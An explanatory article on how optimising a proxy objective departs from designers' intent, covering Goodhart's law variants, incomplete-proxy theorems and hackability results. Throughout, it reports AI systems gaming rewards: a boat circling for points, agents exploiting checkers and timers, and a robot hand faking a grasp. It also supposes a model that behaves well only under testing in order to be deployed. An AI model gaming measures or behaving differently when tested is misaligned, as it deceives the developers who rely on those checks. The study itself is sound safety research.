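# How optimising a single objective departs from the designer's intent, and what safety bounds can do about it

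## Objectives, intent and proxies

Engineers often build an AI system by choosing a quantity and having a computer search for behaviour that maximises it. They choose the quantity because they expect a high value to go along with the result they want. But the search can find behaviour that scores very well and that the engineers would immediately reject, even when all the software works correctly. AI safety researchers study why this happens and how to address it, either by writing better objectives or by setting limits that hold when an objective is wrong.

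The field's usual example is a program that the AI company OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei recount in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

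The *objective* is the quantity that a system maximises, written so that a machine can compute it. In this example, it is the game score. The *intent* is what the designer wants the system to bring about, including anything left unwritten. Here, the designer wanted the boat to finish the race, presumably without catching fire. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the intent. The score was a proxy for racing well, and nearly every objective is a proxy for something.

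OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The *reward function* assigns that reward: so many points for a target, none for a lap. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the objective for a policy π is the expected total

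J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

and training looks for a π that makes J large. Nothing else about the policy counts in the search. If two policies have the same J, training has no reason to favour the one that crosses the finishing line.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search favours options that score high. A program that tried ten random ways of steering and kept the best would exert very little, and it would probably miss the lagoon loop, which takes steady turning and exact timing. Long training exerts far more. *Countdown-Code* (2026) traces such failures in language models to imperfect reward signals combined with sufficient optimisation pressure, and finds that they can arise in otherwise well-behaved models. More pressure would not have corrected the boat's behaviour. The loop scored higher than any normal run of the course could, so a stronger optimiser would at best have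 found a higher-scoring loop.

### Why designers use one number

A search procedure compares options and keeps the better one, so it needs a way to rank any two options it might encounter, and the rankings must not form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Assigning a number to each option meets both requirements. Most methods for training neural networks also require a measure of how much better one option is, because they adjust the policy in small steps towards higher values.

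A designer who uses two scores must still decide how to trade one against the other. Suppose the scores measure a boat's speed and damage. If one policy arrives sooner and another arrives with less damage, the search cannot rank them until somebody decides how much speed to give up to avoid a given amount of damage, which combines the two scores into one. A search can instead keep every option that no other beats on both scores, but somebody then has to choose among those. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests combining several rewards, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest, since a combination may be harder to game. The optimiser still receives a single number, and the paper warns that some bad behaviour may inflate all the rewards together.

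Occasionally the score is exactly what the designers want. In chess or Go, a win scores +1, and the designers want the program to win. Strong optimisation then does what they hoped, sometimes by means they would not have thought of. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 was so unconventional that some players suspected an operator's error, and AlphaGo won the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, attributes discoveries of this sort and exploits like the lagoon loop to the same optimisation process. The surprise was welcome in Go because the score left out nothing important to the designers.

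Most tasks come without such a score. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding only them gives a learning program nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on game score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Other intentions are hard to define, such as using an appropriately polite tone, and some take too much effort to check. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the work for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example,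 so the designers use a substitute, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

Designers can make some proxies safer by construction. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps, and notes that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward is the change in a measure Φ of how good each position is, Φ(new position) − Φ(old position), with an adjustment if later rewards count for less. A boat that circles back to where it began earns a total of zero, however many circles it makes. Adding such rewards to a reward for finishing speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The designer must still reward the right final outcome, which the CoastRunners score never did.

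OpenAI responded to the boat by looking for better objectives, proposing to learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people try to complete the course, and to add human feedback, a very small amount of which might have stopped the circling. Both proposals are sensible, but human approval is still a proxy, even though it is a much richer measure than a game score. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

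### Two gaps between intent and behaviour

The lagoon loop is a case of *misspecification*, in which the objective misstates the intent, so a system that maximises it does not do what the designer intended. A gap can also open between the objective and the trained system. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal even though the reward was correct throughout training.

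Their main example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. A correct visit earns positive reward and an incorrect one negative reward. During training, a second program, the "expert", visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept accumulating penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It still got around obstacles easily.

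Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* only when the system remains capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits a different goal. They do not claim that the system represents a goal internally or wants to pursue it. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which they count as a failure of capability. An incompetent agent usually scored 0 or 1 in this world, while an agent that competently followed a bad guide scored well below zero.

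In these two examples, the reward record shows which gap occurred. The boat scored highly while behaving wrongly, whereas the sphere agent's reward fell. The gaps can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game in which an agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to go to the end of the level, which had been nearly equivalent in training. If the designers had also been wrong to reward coins, both gaps would have been present.

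Misspecification is the subject here, but even a perfect objective could still produce a system that pursues something else, through misgeneralisation. The two problems also have different remedies. In another of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. After training on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, it went on gathering shields in longer episodes even once the monsters had gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. More varied training helps when the reward is right but the experience is too narrow, and helps much less when the reward itself is wrong. In that case, general improvements in ability may even make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of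 reward. Improving its model of the world lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists met misspecification long before machine learning researchers did. In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed their approach to managing money, and Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, reviewed the troubled results at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He remarked there that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart 1984). He later described the remark as a throwaway joke, but the observation behind it was serious. The oil shock and inflation of those years would have disturbed many economic relationships anyway, yet the breakdowns seemed worst in the quantities that governments had picked as targets.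 McIntyre (2000), in a short history of Goodhart's law, reports the standard explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell similarly concluded in the same period that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular test items. In another, Soviet factories with a target for weight made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while those with a target for the number of items made the smallest. Both targets distorted production, but in different ways. Campbell still thought test scores might well be good indicators of achievement if teachers aimed at general competence.

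The best-known wording is more recent. *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities, follows the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence, and stronger because it omits his "tend to". OpenAI grants that imperfect proxies often work well. Goodhart's softer version is more useful to a designer because it leaves open how much pressure a given measure can bear.

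The law entered AI safety largely through a paper by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour: negative side effects, reward hacking, oversight that takes too many resources to provide often, unsafe exploration during learning, and conditions that differ from those of training. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right.

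They illustrate Goodhart's law with the cleaning robot. In ordinary use, a robot that gets through more bleach may well be cleaning more. If the designer then rewards bleach consumption, the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The bankers and contractors of the earlier cases had interests of their own to serve, and this robot needs none. The correlation was real among the ways of cleaning that anyone had observed, and the reward sent the search outside them. (Later writers distinguish four variants of the law, according to why the correlation fails.)

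"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) lists Goodhart's law as one of several sources of reward hacking. Sensors show only part of the world, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. More complicated software has more places for an exploit, and a learned reward model may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs. A reward must also be implemented in some physical device, which a sufficiently capable system could tamper with. The list answers an objection the paper raises, that each bad objective merely reflects one designer's incompetence and the remedy is to take more care. If the failures share general causes, care in each case will catch only some of them, and the causes are worth researching. The paper supports the claim that the causes are general with examples from very different domains, but does not prove it.

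### What reward hacking is

*Reward hacking* means scoring high on the objective without doing what the designer intended. Many writers use *specification gaming* as a synonym, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves *reward hacking* for exploits that a model learns during training and *specification gaming* for exploits of a flawed task description once the model is in use.

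An ordinary bug makes a program depart from its specification, so a programmer can find it by comparing the two. In reward hacking, the specification itself is wrong, so this check passes. One StarCraft II experiment rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some of those units could regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again. The code worked as written. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator, which was a bug in the usual sense. Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which the designer fixes by revising the reward, from bugs, which the designer fixes by repairing the environment, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction makes no difference to a learning algorithm, because exploiting a bug can also earn reward.

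As a result, developers cannot detect the problem from the training score. The boat scored higher than the people it was compared with, so by that measure it was the better racer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that developers log measures of the real task separately from the reward.

Reward hacking also differs from disobedience, in which a system receives an instruction and ignores it. The CoastRunners program's training included no instruction to finish the race. Its only guidance was the score, which it followed closely. The distinction is harder to draw for current language models, because they receive their tasks in words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites cases in which such models exploited visible tests, reused stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance on programming tasks. It also cites a benchmark in which the exploit rate was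 0.6 per cent for one model and 13.9 per cent for a related model with further reinforcement learning. A model that tampers with a timer after a plain request for faster code has both gamed a measure and ignored an instruction. A clearer request may stop it from ignoring the instruction, but if training rewarded the timer's reading, the incentive to game the timer remains.

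## How a proxy and a goal come apart

A robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain, and a contractor paid for test gains can teach students the answers. These break the connection between a measure and a goal in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

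G(s) is the value of the goal in a state of the world s, and M(s) is the value of the proxy, or metric. A decision-maker who cannot observe G accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c applies more optimisation pressure.

### Regressional: selecting for error

Most measures contain some error. In the simplest model,

M = G + X,

where X is random noise, independent of G. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a high X. An employer who hires the applicant with the best interview will usually get somebody who is able and who also had a good day. The new employee will then tend to do somewhat worse than the interview suggested, although nobody cheated.

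Suppose that G and X both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected goal for an option that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = m/2.

The two parts of the score have identical distributions, so on average each contributes half of it. An option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. If a search picks the best of 100 options, the winner scores about 3.5 on average and has a goal value of about 1.8. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and has a goal value of about 2.7. The overestimate grows, but so does the goal. More searching still pays here, though less than the scores suggest. (A search that could see G directly would reach about 2.5 and 3.9.)

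This reassuring result depends on the curves being normal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that whether optimisation stays useful depends on how heavy the error's tail is (how common its extreme values are) compared with the goal's.

Machine learning has the same problem when a program must learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything out. The program estimates how good each option is and picks the one with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it has overestimated. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) bounds the resulting loss by the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so overestimating a single poor option by enough can lead to a bad choice. Pessimism means lowering the estimates where there is little data.

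Better measurement reduces the noise. A second measurement with independent error gives an estimate of the top scorer's true value that is accurate on average, which is one reason researchers hold back test data. Halving every score, as in the formula, also makes the estimate accurate on average, but it doesn't change the ranking. Lowering scores to correct for noise changes which option is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others.

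*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that this variant is what Goodhart's law was about. The objection has some force, since the goal's expected value in the example is half the score at every level, and that regularity never collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant still treat the variant as the most fundamental, because it occurs with any inexact metric.

### Extremal: leaving the familiar region

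People usually learn how a proxy relates to a goal under ordinary conditions. Selecting for very high values of the proxy can lead to conditions where the relationship is different. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy simplifies the goal and leaves an error that is small in the region anyone has observed but grows outside it. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself switches at some point a:

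G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Damage above that limit would then be worse than the readings indicate, and calibrating the gauge in moderate winds would not reveal the error.

In machine learning, a proxy can diverge from the goal because of underfitting, in which a model is too simple for the relationship it has to capture. Suppose the true value of some setting x is x − 0.05x², but engineers have data only for x between 0 and 1. A straight line, M = x, fits those data to within 0.05. If a system maximises M and can choose any x up to 30, it will choose 30 and predict a value of 30, while the true value is −15. The true value peaks at 5, when x = 10. Up to that point, raising the proxy also raises the true value.

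Limiting how far the search can move from the observed region would help, as would checking the goal itself before going further. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) recommends limited optimisation and metrics that people can revise, and advises particular caution when a system moves outside the range of its data. Halving the scores would not help, because x = 30 would still come first. More data from the same narrow range would help only if they were precise enough to reveal the curve.

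If the proxy's only error is random noise, limiting the search gives a worse result. In the regressional example, a designer who stopped at 100 options instead of 10,000 would lose nearly a whole unit of the goal and avoid no harm. The right amount of caution therefore depends on which kind of error the proxy has, and the designer cannot tell that from the score alone.

### Causal: acting on the measure

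In the first two variants, the decision-maker only selects among states. Causal failures arise when the decision-maker intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy and the goal are related. For example, test scores correlate with learning because learning raises scores, but a teacher who alters the marks raises scores without improving learning.

Manheim and Garrabrant list three places to intervene. A teacher could set the metric directly by altering the marks. The teacher could also act on an intermediate step between the goal and the metric, for instance by supplying the answers that pupils write down. Or the teacher could act on a shared cause, such as general exam technique that helps pupils on two different tests. Training everyone in it may raise both sets of scores, but a pupil's result on one test will then probably be a poorer guide to their result on the other.

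A proxy can diverge from the goal even when the designer's model was accurate at the start, because acting on the model can change the conditions it describes. A developer may use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but building enough windmills there will change the wind speeds.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, are a machine-learning example. Correct code passes its tests, so a pass is evidence of correct code until the agent finds another way to pass. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, analysed recorded runs in which agents had collected rewards through exploits. Signs that distinguished these runs from honest work included commands that searched for and read the checking program's files. The agents had been prompted to look for exploits, so the runs show how agents can exploit a checking program, but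 not how often they do so unprompted.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains an example that fits the causal pattern, although the paper doesn't use that label. An agent must pass through an intermediate state that is valuable only because it leads to the final goal. The designer's proxy gives the full reward at the goal, but also a twentieth of that reward for each step in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can try again, so it earns more per step by staying in the intermediate state forever.

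The remedy is to find out what causes what, preferably by experiment, and to block ways of raising the metric that do not serve the goal. For example, a developer can keep the tests where the agent cannot read or change them. More observations of how the metric and the goal normally relate do not help, because they only confirm a correlation that intervening on the metric will break.

Manheim argues that general caution is also a weak defence here. Suppose an official culls birds to protect crops, unaware that the birds also eat other pests. An instruction to minimise side effects would not stop the cull, because the official would use the same faulty model to predict them. A reviewer of the predicted outcome would miss the problem too. Manheim offers this view as provisional, and it applies mainly to limits on predicted effects. A rule that restricts which methods a system may use does not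 depend on the prediction.

A commenter on Manheim's post suggested making a system explain how its plan will raise the score. If it plans to raise scores on a happiness questionnaire by breaking into the server, a person can reject the plan without understanding how the break-in would work. Manheim replied that people often do not understand the domain well enough for this. His objection seems right for the birds example but not for the questionnaire.

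### Adversarial: somebody else's goal

The last variant needs a second agent with goals of its own. The standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding them. The reward had changed what those people wanted. If an agent's original goal is G_A and the authority pays according to its metric M_R, the agent's new goal is

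G_A + M_R.

The agent then looks for any way to raise M_R, including ways the authority never considered. In the cobra case, people produced more dead snakes by breeding cobras, which no one had been doing when the authority chose its measure.

An agent can also exploit a metric without being offered anything. Suppose the authority selects on M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the authority's goal and X is an error it assumes is harmless. An agent who knows this can make high values of X coincide with something the agent wants. When the authority later selects for high M_R, it also selects for high X, and so serves the agent's goal.

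A search engine's ranking model may learn from past data that useful web pages have many links pointing to them. Once site owners know this, they can buy links to rank higher. A trained model could also manipulate the measure used to judge it. If its goals differed from its developer's and it could recognise a test, it might behave well in tests in order to be deployed, and choosing the best-behaved model would not screen it out.

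Defences against an adversary include secret or changing measures, audits, and incentives that reduce the gain from gaming. Keeping a measure secret does not reduce random noise, and a second independent measurement, which works well against noise, fails once an adversary learns about it and games both. "Some Comments on 'Goodhart Taxonomy'" argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use. The category does overlap with the others, since an adversary succeeds by causing or worsening one of the other three failures.

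Real cases often mix the variants. The case of the robot that pours away bleach is extremal, because the robot has left the range of behaviour anyone had observed, and also causal, because it has acted directly on the metric. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. It adds that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce the goal.

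### When the proxy leaves something out

The variants explain why a proxy fails, but not how much a designer stands to lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) work out that loss in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for a common kind of proxy, which measures some of the things a person values and omits the rest.

In their model, a state of the world s consists of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. The attributes share limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy until it can go no higher.

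Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

An example with two goods shows how this can lower utility. Let utility be ln a + ln b, the proxy be a alone, and the budget limit a + b to at most 10. The robot starts at (1, 1), with most of the budget unspent.

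| a (the proxy) | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the robot can raise a without touching b, and utility rises with the proxy. At (9, 1) the budget runs out, and from then on the robot can raise a only by lowering b. Moving a small amount from b to a changes utility at a rate of 1/a − 1/b, which is about −0.89 at (9, 1). The next 10 per cent rise in the proxy cancels the person's entire gain, and utility then falls without limit as b approaches zero. The best split was (5, 5), with a utility of 3.22.

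Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to make utility collapse. Consider all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given utility. If this set is *compact* for every level of utility, and the attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough, then optimising the proxy will eventually push utility below any chosen level. Compactness here means roughly that moving the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Conversely, without compactness, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

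"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises this proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

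### What produces the collapse

The two goods must compete for the same budget, because if a and b had separate budgets, the robot could maximise a and would have no reason to reduce b. One peer reviewer of the paper remarked that the result depends heavily on the assumption that everything rises with every attribute, and that readers could easily miss this. Another objected that the robot in the model can alter anything, whereas engineers build systems for particular tasks. This objection is weaker for general-purpose systems, but it is true that a robot can only reduce a good if it has some means of affecting it.

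For the proxy to do harm, the omitted good must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gain. If something prevented b from dropping below 1, the robot would stop at (9, 1), and the person would keep the whole gain of 2.20. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) raises this objection to the theorem. In its example, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. This is the same kind of problem as the logarithmic one above, in different units. Maximising x leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. A person who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, loses, but one who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gains slightly. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is not enough to show that a proxy will do harm.

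Utility must also be able to fall without limit. With √a + √b in place of the logarithms, utility starts at 2, reaches 4 at (9, 1) and ends at 3.16 when b reaches zero. The robot still overshoots, but the person ends up better off than at the start. Neth objects that compactness therefore excludes reasonable utility functions that limit how bad things can get, even though proxies can do damage under those too.

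Finally, the trade must at some point start to lower utility. Neth gives a case in which utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each unit the robot moves from x to y removes 1 from utility and adds 2. Compactness fails, and maximising the proxy also maximises utility. With the logarithms, the trade eventually lowers utility because each further unit of a adds less and each lost unit of b removes more.

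### The two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. If b stays at 1, the robot can only use the remaining budget, and it stops at (9, 1) with a utility of 2.20. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy then also raises utility. But the robot must leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. A peer reviewer added that holding attributes constant is not always desirable. For example, if the height of a growing tree is among the omitted attributes, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree back.

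The second remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This is not enough, because a robot might destroy much of b for a tiny gain in a before the person could react. The safest response would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when that serves the proxy. The person should then name the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the gain in utility per unit of resource used. At (9, 1), the sensitivity of b is 1 and that of a is about 0.11, so the person names b. The robot shifts resources back to b, and at (8, 2) utility has risen to 2.77. At (5, 5) the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot.

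If the person is slow to respond, the robot will run past (5, 5) and start to deplete *a* instead. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond and does not interfere with their attempts to redirect it. A reviewer raised a deeper problem. Working out the sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function, and a person who knew that could give it to the robot directly. Other researchers have a system learn, through continued interaction, what the person values.

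The two remedies can be combined. At each interval, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. If the functions are suitably smooth and curved, this process converges on the best possible state, whereas either remedy alone guarantees only an improvement. The combination also requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

### Naming everything is not enough

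A proxy can fail even if it includes every attribute that matters, because it may weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Some proxies that rise with both figures are still highest when the program gives up satisfaction entirely.

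The same can happen with the two goods. The proxy 99 ln a + ln b includes both, but a robot that maximises it chooses (9.9, 0.1), where the person's utility is −0.01. Unlike with the proxy that ignored b, the robot stops there. Cross and colleagues show that the possible damage depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Some wrongly weighted proxy will lead to the worst state on that frontier. If even that state is acceptable, wrong weights alone cannot cause serious harm.

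Close agreement across most states gives no guarantee either. In another of their examples, a program controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It assigns three of them the same value that people do, but it assigns the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a strong optimiser will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the objectives a system might acquire, which their model does not include.

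## When further optimisation starts to do harm

In the example with two goods, the robot's early steps raised both the proxy and the person's utility, and only its later steps did harm. If a proxy had no such turning point, a system could maximise it without limit, and nobody would need to know how strong the optimiser was. Researchers have looked for proxies like this and found very few.

### Proxies with no turning point

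Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of what such a proxy would have to be. Take a set of policies Π and two reward functions, the proxy and the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under each. The pair is *hackable* if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

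Optimising a proxy can do harm if the set of available policies, Π, contains two policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If Π contains no such policies, the proxy and the true reward are *unhackable*, and a search within Π that keeps raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Two kinds of unhackable proxy are easy to find but of little use. A constant proxy gives every policy the same score, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but it is no help in choosing between them. A proxy that puts all policies in the same order as the true reward is no easier to get right than the true reward itself. Designers would like a proxy between these two that leaves out details and is still safe.

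A proxy can sometimes omit something the designer values and still be unhackable. Take a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy scores the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 0, any rise in the proxy means at least one more clean room upstairs. The owner loses at most a clean kitchen in exchange and is never worse off overall, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. In this house, omissions are harmless only while the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than any single room the proxy counts.

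Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, it earns 0.5 on both, so the proxy rises while the true reward halves.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose a set of policies contains an *open* subset, which means roughly that a designer can change the probability of every action slightly in any direction and stay inside the set. Then any unhackable pair of rewards, neither of them constant, must rank all the policies in the set identically. The set of all stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to actions, meets this condition.

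In the proof, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is how often the policy takes that action there (its *visit count*). Expected reward is therefore linear in the visit counts, like a slope with constant steepness. If the slopes for two reward functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, some direction leads up one and down the other, and an open set always leaves room to move that way.

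Looking only at good policies does not help, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one still contains an open subset. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. One example is the set of policies that never randomise in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward on a finite set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Some, but not all, infinite sets without an open subset also allow unhackable proxies.

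The theorem for finite sets guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so the designer still has to find it. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 orderings of them. For each of the 12, Skalse and colleagues found only one pair of policies that a simplified reward could treat as equal without becoming constant. A designer who merged a different pair would not have the theorem's guarantee.

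A guarantee against reward hacking may also cover only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that scores best on that proxy. If the second policy scores higher on the proxy than the reference, it is therefore no worse under the true reward. The proof does not cover the intermediate policies that training passes through.

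Even with a correct reward function, optimisation can do harm if the system plans with a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as *exploitable* if some policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and derives the result of Skalse and colleagues as a special case. Their exception for finite sets of policies has no counterpart for world models. The paper does offer a weaker guarantee, which ignores errors below a chosen size and requires the system to plan no further ahead than a calculated "safe horizon".

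These results show that harm is possible, but not that it is likely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of hackability "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no robot will come across that policy while learning to wash up. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small errors in the ranking, or weighting each error by how likely training is to run into it. The theorem still shows that a designer cannot write a reward for a narrow task and rely on it never to conflict with wider values. Whether a conflict matters in practice depends on which options a search for high scores selects.

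### Why the tails decide

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model options with the same equation as in the regressional case, M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G the goal and X the error. They keep only the options with the highest M and examine how G changes as the selection becomes stricter. For most of the paper, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

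Whether further optimisation does harm depends on the error's *tail*, the rate at which larger and larger errors become rare. Under a normal curve, they become rare extremely fast. An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws are the usual example. If the chance falls as x^−2.5, errors twice as large are about 5.7 times as rare, whatever size you start from.

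Suppose the goal's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy's correlation with it is 0.99, which most designers would consider very good. The proxy's error either follows a normal curve or has a power-law tail of x^−2.5, with the same variance in both cases. The average goal value among the options kept is then as follows.

| Options kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
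| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 per cent | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the goal peaks at about 0.97 when the search keeps the top 3 or 4 per cent. As selection becomes stricter, it falls almost to its level with no selection. A designer who checked only the overall correlation, or only the top tenth, would see no difference between the two proxies.

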